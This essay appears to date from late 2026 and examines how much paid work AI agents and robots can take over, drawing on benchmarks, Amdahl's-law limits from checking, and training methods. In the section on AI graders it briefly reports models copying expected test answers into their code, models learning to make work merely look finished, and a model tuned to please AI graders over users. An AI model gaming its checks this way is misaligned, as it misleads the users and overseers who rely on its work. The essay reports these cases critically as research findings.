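Physical work takes up nearly half of the hours Americans work, but hardly any of the tests so far include it. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, could find a supplier of tungsten cubes, but people had to stock the shelves. Even in computer work, an agent that does most of a job's tasks may raise output much less than you would expect from its scores, because people still have to check its work and do the rest of the job.

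### How much work fits on a computer?

Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) estimates that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home. These jobs tend to pay well, so they account for 46% of wages. The economists see 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. They found lower shares in poorer countries.

The 37% is a rough estimate of the share of whole jobs that AI could do without a robot. It leaves out computer work within other jobs, such as a nurse's record-keeping, which a count of working hours would include. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates US job tasks by how well current robots perform them. It classifies 54% of working hours as cognitive or interpersonal and 46% as physical, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026).

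The main benchmarks cover only part of the 54%. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out meetings with clients. Customer-service tests include conversation, but usually with a simulated customer.

Graders also have to judge the work soon after it is finished. A GDPval comparison takes about an hour. In that time, a grader can judge whether a marketing plan looks good, but can't tell whether it will bring in customers or whether a recruiter chose the right candidate.

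### Language models that control robots

Language models have recently become much better at physical tasks, at least in simulation. *RoboDojo* (2026) introduced a test of 24 skills, including folding, pouring and inserting plugs, with simulated and real robots. In Anthropic's own run of the simulated part, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%.

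Researchers at Apple (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*) got even better results with a real robot arm. They connected Claude Opus 5.5 to three cameras and let it move the arm by writing code, without any ready-made skills for grasping or placing things. After each movement, the model looked at the result and revised its plan. When a book lay too flat to pick up, the system pushed it to the edge of the table and gripped it there.

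Opus 5.5 attempted twelve table-top tasks nine times each and succeeded in 104 of the 108 trials. Two models built for robots succeeded in 49 and 30 trials. The comparison somewhat favours Opus because it could recover from controller errors that ended the other models' trials.

Practice helps too. Bagherieh and colleagues let an agent keep notes and code from earlier attempts at RoboDojo's simulated two-arm tasks, without retraining the model. The agent's success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%.

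But the real arm was slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of waiting for the model to reason. Putting a bowl on a plate took about eight minutes. Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet practical.

Robots with hands and legs are harder to control. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November test by Artificial Analysis in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes.

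### From a simulation to a paid shift

A robot at work has to succeed far more often than these systems do. A warehouse robot that handled 1,000 items a day at the 96.3% success rate of Apple's real-world trials would fail 37 times a day, and someone would have to sort out each failure. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain (*Where Autonomy Works*, 2026) that robots already in commercial warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, which would mean between one and ten failures a day.

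Mistakes also matter more outside a simulation, where a restaurant would have to pay to replace a broken dish. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a simulated dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

The cost of running the model is another obstacle. In an experiment by Robocurve that Laurente-Ticong describes, an Astra model directed physical arms to stand three bottles upright. Better control software raised its success from five in ten attempts to ten in ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. The cost of the AI fell from $164 per attempt to about $13. At 15 attempts an hour, the AI still costs about $190 an hour for a task a person does in seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls roughly tenfold a year, so this obstacle may be temporary.

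### Robots in factories and homes

Rivière and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, assessed what robots could do without human control. The table shows five of the tasks they assessed.

| Task | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pick and place varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use |
| Deliver food | Pilot use in small areas |
| Fold basic laundry | Works in the laboratory |
| Clean a kitchen | Serious limits even in the laboratory |
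| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research |

Robots that do paid work mostly handle simple tasks in places arranged for them. One company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the results were acceptable, but the towels were very similar. A family's laundry includes jeans and inside-out T-shirts, which robots fold ten to twenty times more slowly than people.

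The same is true of humanoid robots in factories. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot from the company Figure positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. It worked for about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage for the pilot.

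Homes vary much more. In September 2026, Figure reported that its newer robots completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. Without training on a large dataset of human behaviour, they completed 9%. The training made a large difference, but few people would keep a cleaner who failed 44% of the time. Figure's rival 1X sells a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human expert for tasks it can't do.

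Anthropic's estimate that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks, or 34% of all working hours, seems generous compared with these results. It is that high because it includes work that robots can do only in settings built for them, such as an assembly line, which makes up about half of physical work. Robots can't do another 26% at all. That leaves about 24% of physical work, or 11% of all working hours, that robots can do in less controlled places.

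Robots are still too expensive for most of even that work. Anthropic estimates that they are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks. One of these is packing by hand, which costs $45,400 a year with a robot and $49,000 with a person, according to El Español. For welding, cleaning or washing dishes, a robot costs about four to six times as much as a person. If equipment prices keep falling by 3% a year, Anthropic expects the competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10%. This forecast assumes that the past price trend continues, so the share could grow much faster if mass production or more general AI made robots cheaper to build and set up.

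### Driverless taxis

Taxi drivers have the highest score in Anthropic's robot index, and services such as Waymo's already carry passengers without a driver. Rivière and Denain consider navigation robots' most mature ability, because small errors in position rarely matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass.

Robotaxi companies made the problem easier by choosing where to drive, and people monitor some of the services remotely. Trips within the service area need no driver, but if only 60% of a city's taxi trips start and end there, the other 40% still need one. Some drivers also help elderly passengers carry their shopping to the door, which the car can't do. A task can therefore be fully automated in one place while people still do much of the occupation's work.

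### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week, spending 32 on clients' books and 8 on talking to the clients. If an AI system takes over the books, at no cost and without errors, she can serve at most five times as many clients, because talking to them would then fill her whole week.

This is Amdahl's law, the same limit that applies to research projects. If AI does a share s of a job's hours, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of

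1 / (1 − s).

When s is 80%, the limit is 5. It doubles to 10 if AI also takes over half of the remaining hours, so taking over the last few tasks raises the limit more than taking over the first ones.

Checking reduces the gain a great deal. Let c be the time needed to check the AI's work and f the time spent redoing failures, both as shares of the time the work used to take. The factor becomes

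1 / (1 − s + s × (c + f)).

Experts took about 27% as long to review GPT-5's work on GDPval as to do the tasks themselves. The table uses this figure for c, and the last column shows the results if people redo 26% of the work.

| Share of hours AI does | No checking | With checking | With checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
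| 90% | 10 times | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |

Once we count the time spent checking and redoing the AI's work, raising the share of hours it covers from 80% to 95% barely helps. Making the AI reliable enough to need less checking would help far more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic version of this argument in May. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). That tenfold gain matches the table's column without checking, but it also requires ten times as much demand. If the accountant's firm can't find more clients, it needs fewer accountants, even though AI can't do the whole job. A month later, Amodei argued that the technology might inherently cause lasting job losses.

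Bottlenecks also arise between jobs. In a column for the research network CEPR, Dingel and Neiman warned that jobs people can do at home probably depend on jobs they can't. An architect who designs five times as many houses needs more builders to construct them.

### A company full of agents

Anthropic has adopted its own agents about as thoroughly as any company could, so its employees' experience shows where the bottlenecks appear. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

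Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If Claude worked twice as fast, a session would therefore end only 10% sooner. The share of sessions that employees used to manage agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

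TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that from the end of 2025 to mid-2026, Anthropic's code commits per engineer rose about fivefold, contracts per legal worker about threefold, and deals per salesperson only 1.7-fold. Anthropic still has people make sales calls, so the gain in sales was smaller, as we would expect from the bottleneck argument. Growing demand for Anthropic's products may explain part of even that gain. Commit counts probably overstate engineers' productivity.

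### What people hand over

Most workplaces use AI much less than they theoretically could. In March 2026, Anthropic compared the 2023 exposure ratings with records of how people use Claude at work. In computing and mathematics, 94% of tasks were theoretically within a language model's reach, but recorded use covered only 33%.

AI use is spreading, but it covers most of the work in very few occupations. In 49% of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Somerstep and colleagues found use for at least three quarters of tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, though they relied on older ChatGPT conversations. Such measures count a task once enough conversations match it, even if most people in the occupation never use AI.

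People also stay involved in much of the work they bring to AI. According to Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*, Anthropic's June 2026 report found that 93% of conversations produced something tangible, such as a document, a script or an explanation. For tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude more often assisted people than replaced their effort. In the accompanying survey of 9,700 users, just over 35% expected AI to be capable of most of their work within a year, while most apparently did not, even though people who already use AI are unlikely to be sceptical of it.

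An earlier Anthropic report shows that Claude can handle longer tasks when a person is involved. For conversations from November 2025, Claude estimated whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, when companies sent tasks through the programming interface, the success rate fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours of human work. In chats, where users can correct Claude along the way, it would fall to 50% only at about 19 hours. Both figures probably overstate Claude's abilities because users choose which tasks to bring, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges.

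Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in US labour productivity. Allowing for failed tasks reduced this estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for bottlenecks reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Trials and national statistics

Controlled trials measure AI's effect on workers more directly. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but the result was unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it.

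The 15% gain among customer-support workers shows that AI can also help. Both studies tested systems much weaker than those of late 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

National productivity figures show no surge so far. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. That growth is consistent with AI contributing 0.6 to 0.8 points or nothing.

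Pay and employment data are mixed. A study of 25,000 Danish workers, mentioned in The Decoder, found no measurable change in wages or working hours despite high AI use. Stanford researchers using millions of US salary records found that employment fell 13% among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, while their experienced colleagues kept their jobs. A decline limited to one group may not show up in national totals.

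### Why are the totals so modest?

The physical half of the economy can't be the whole explanation. If AI made workers 1.6 times as productive in jobs that can be done from home, employers could produce the same output while spending about 17% less on wages across the whole economy. Nothing like that has happened, so AI can't yet have made most computer work that much more productive.

Some researchers attribute the gap between what AI can do and how much companies use it to slow adoption. Bohnsack, in *The Quiet Displacement*, replies that the gap may also reflect unreliable results, the cost of checking them and legal constraints. Anthropic's experience supports his point about checking, because the company was eager to use agents but ran short of human attention. Low pass rates on office benchmarks also suggest that checking limits use, since doing the work by hand may be just as quick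 if a manager has to inspect every report for hidden errors.

Still, companies can leave a workable technology unused for years. Before the pandemic, just over 5% of Americans worked from home, although up to 37% of jobs could be done there. The main obstacles were habit and organisation, and employers overcame them within weeks once they had no choice. Companies that use AI have to make similar changes, such as deciding who reviews an agent's work and what to do with the time it saves.

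Liability is harder to separate from reliability because both can lead people to spend time checking an agent's work. An accountant who signs the books is responsible for them whoever prepared them, so she may check the agent's work even after it has been right a hundred times. Liability has less direct evidence behind it than the other explanations, though it probably matters a great deal in medicine and law.

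Economic statistics could miss a moderate productivity gain, but not a fivefold one. If AI saves 30% of the time on tasks that fill a tenth of all working hours, output per hour rises by about 3%. Spread over three years, that is about 1% a year, which is easy to miss among normal economic fluctuations. Official figures can also miss improvements that nobody pays extra for, such as a clearer report at the same price.

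Poor reliability and the cost of checking seem the most likely main causes for the year to September 2026, with slow reorganisation adding to them. The statistics end before Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the share of freelance projects that the best agent could complete. If better models remove much of the need for checking, slow reorganisation will become the larger obstacle, and productivity could then grow much faster without further advances in AI.

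## Could present training methods close the remaining gaps?

An agent that fails to meet an employer's standard today might still be trained to meet it with present methods. The accountant's monthly reconciliation may be an example, because a model could practice on plenty of past accounts. Researchers disagree about how much paid work is like this.

### Is enough data all it takes?

In the 2025 podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told Dwarkesh Patel that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". His colleague Trenton Bricken expected this to happen within five years, even if AI research stalled and companies had to teach the models every task separately. Both thought the cost would be small compared with white-collar workers' salaries.

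A bolder version of the 2025 claim followed in 2026. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the AI companies' main research bet as training models on millions of checkable tasks, in the hope that they acquire general skills such as recovering from mistakes over weeks of work. If the bet succeeds, practice on some tasks will prepare a model for others. The 2025 claim could be true even if skills hardly carried over between tasks, but automation would then be far more expensive.

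### Practice with a checker

Reinforcement learning on a checkable task, such as an old reconciliation with a known answer, typically works as follows:

1. The model attempts the task many times. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the number at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.
2. A program compares each attempt with the known answer and scores it, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
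3. The training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. It then adjusts the model to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
4. The model moves on to another task, and the process repeats.

If one of ten attempts is right, the average score is 0.1, so the correct attempt counts as +0.9 and each failure as −0.1. If all ten fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success would fail 100 attempts in a row about 90% of the time. Developers therefore pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn from practice.

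Some researchers doubt that this practice teaches models anything new. Patel mentioned a Tsinghua University study in which models without it solved as many problems as models with it when given enough tries. Practice had raised the success rate of single attempts but not pass@k. Douglas replied that the study had probably used little computing power, and that systems for chess and Go had learned from this kind of feedback to play better than any human. An employer may not care who is right, because going from one success in ten to nine in ten is the improvement most office work needs.

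Patel argues that, besides a reliable check, the model needs to be able to start the same task repeatedly from the same position. Coding allows this because each of a thousand agents can have an identical copy of the program. Amazon, however, would block a thousand agents that were practising buying things on its site, so developers build copies of websites and office programs instead. AI may soon do much of this slow work, but nobody can build a faithful copy of a court case or an election.

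### When an AI marks the work

Most office work has no answer key. To train a model on it, developers can have experts write a rubric and a second model grade each attempt against it. The score is the share of criteria met. A rubric for a memo on whether to sell a building might require the right valuation, mention of a risk found in the files and a clear recommendation.

Training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the work is good. A memo that lists every conceivable risk will get credit for including the one in the rubric, but the reader won't know which risk matters. Even automated grading can reward the wrong thing. Douglas described models that found the tests for their code and copied the expected answers into it.

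In the Center for AI Safety's tests on freelance projects, an AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. If a developer used that judge to train a model, people would reject at least 65% of the projects the judge rewarded. The model would probably get better at making work look finished, like the attractive bathroom picture with no proper design behind it.

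Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra has this fault. He finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, and some users he quotes praise the model highly, especially for its mathematics. A company can have people check a sample of the rewarded work, but that adds back much of the cost the AI grader was meant to save.

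### Faster checks, larger gains?

If checking is what matters, models should improve most where checks are quick. Douglas expected as much in 2025. He thought AI would help to win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more intermediate results that someone can verify. The scores that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor mostly fit this pattern:

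| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (working out what a compiled program does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 78.5% | 100% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers marked by a model) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |

The last row is an exception, since code is easy to test. The Remote Labor Index is a more important exception in the other direction. Human judges decide whether a ring or a floor plan is acceptable, yet the best score more than doubled between July and November, so slow checks don't rule out fast progress. But Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that a lot of work on extending reinforcement learning beyond easily checked tasks has not yet achieved much, and that models still have worse judgement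 than an intern in many parts of software engineering.

### Games without instructions

The best evidence that skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each move does and how to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to see how many moves they needed.

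In spring 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. When ARC Prize let it write code, the model built a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols.

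ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. It now calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

The result weakens but doesn't refute the conclusion of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from January, that the reasoning of leading models was still fundamentally limited by what their training had covered. OpenAI states that its harness settings weren't aimed at ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover training, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games for practice. Games are also among the easiest tasks to replay and check. Claude Opus 5.5's control of a robot arm without ready-made skills is less spectacular but closer to paid work.

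GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on what information the harness kept between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning.

| Effort setting | Own notes only | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

### Can notes replace experience?

An employee's memory matters even more, because it lets her improve at the job over months or years. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed once training ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers can't simply adjust them after every conversation, because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

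Patel's (2025) main objection to Douglas and Bricken was that models don't learn on the job. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, while a model lost whatever it had learned about his style at the end of each session. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, and that collecting more data wouldn't change this much.

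The usual substitute is a set of summaries, stored as text files, that software puts into the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. These summaries leave things out. Patel complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session didn't explain why they had made it. OpenAI has since partly addressed this problem in Codex, where GPT-6 Astra can search its earlier contexts for details missing from its notes.

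Long contexts could hold much of what an employee hears and reads. Patel estimates that this averages about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to roughly two million words over six months of eight-hour working days. OpenAI tests whether models can retrieve specific passages from texts of up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. On the longest texts, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, up from 73.8% for its predecessor. A new employee's first six months of listening and reading would therefore fill a text less than three times as long as those a model can already search well.

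Retrieving a fact is only part of learning a job, though. An agent can read in its notes that a client always pays late in December, but an accountant may not be able to write down how she recognises a suspicious invoice. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support his view to some extent, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it had to rely on what it had written down.

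Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that human learning and reinforcement learning differ only in degree. Models need more examples for each lesson and are worse at judging their own work, but they are improving at both. He thought that some extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, though no company offered this as an easy product. He may well be right, but Patel still had to hire a person, because employers can only use models that already exist.

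### The price of teaching every task

Patel's essay on data reports that teaching a model one skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. If 200 experts each spent 50 hours at $100 an hour, and computing cost as much again, teaching one task would cost $2 million. Teaching all 18,800 tasks in O\*NET would then cost about $38 billion, a little over 1% of the $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn each year. At that price, Douglas and Bricken are right that the training would be worth the money.

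But an O\*NET task covers many different activities. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher there said a model could easily learn this. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares slides differently, and that it doesn't pay to build a training process for each small task in each laboratory. If the biologist's group spends 500 hours a year on the slides at $50 an hour, a $2 million training process would take 80 years to pay for itself.

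If each O\*NET task had 100 local versions that needed separate training, the total cost would rise from $38 billion to $3.8 trillion. A model that already knew the general task would need less practice on each version, so the cost depends mostly on how well skills transfer from the general task to the local versions. Patel accepts that training is worth its cost for common tasks, because one model can apply what it learns across billions of sessions.

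Companies would also have to get the data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and surroundings, producing about 300 years of experience in four months. That would cover roughly 95,000 seven-hour assignments, seven hours being the average length of a GDPval task. This might be plenty for the algorithm Forethought assumes, which learns as efficiently as a person, but today's algorithms could need millions of examples per job.

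Many employers would refuse to let a model learn from their staff, since their competitors could end up using it. Forethought expects AI companies to offer employers high prices, or to train a separate model for each one. Separate models would protect trade secrets but lose much of the saving from training one model for everyone.

### When the result takes years

Spending more money doesn't help much when feedback is slow. A therapist may need a year to find out whether a patient has recovered. A company that treated 10,000 patients with an AI therapist would get 10,000 results after that year, but each result would follow perhaps 50 sessions, and the company would have little evidence of which ones had helped. It also couldn't treat the same patient a thousand times to compare approaches.

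The alternatives are faster but less trustworthy. Simulated patients could repeat the same year of therapy in minutes, but simulated customers in τ-bench were easier to serve than real people. Patients could rate every session, but training on those ratings might teach the AI to agree with patients.

Choosing a research question has the same problem, because it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking. METR and Epoch AI also found that models were weakest at this kind of judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on TasteVal, a benchmark of research taste, but Zvi notes that the test has some serious problems and may measure experimental design instead.

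AI research may be an exception. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers can quickly measure whether a new training method works, for example by how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that a real improvement in learning shows up on many measures at once, which would make it harder to fake, though not impossible.

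### Who has changed their mind?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, said that agents "just don't work". By December they were doing about 80% of his coding, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still saw them make wrong assumptions and act on those assumptions without asking. In October 2026 he wrote that a few professionals now finish years of work in weeks, while most see only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

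Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, remains unconvinced by present methods. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so agents will still need to learn after any amount of prior practice. Sutton also thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with a different training algorithm.

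The optimists' forecasts have a mixed record. Douglas correctly predicted that software agents would soon do about a day of a junior engineer's work. He also predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Less than a month of the year is left, and agents still rely mainly on text files. By Patel's account, Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an AI to do their taxes and leave it to collect the receipts and file the return. The best model still fails most of Surge AI's strictly marked tax assignments, even though they come with all the files.

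Patel's view has changed the most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought this was most of a decade away. He still does not accept the argument he rejected in 2025, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. He expects AI to automate AI research, and the automated researchers to find better ways of learning.

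Forethought makes much the same argument. If the argument is right, the remaining gaps could close within a few years, but present methods would have been enough for only one occupation, AI research, and new methods would have closed the gaps in the others.
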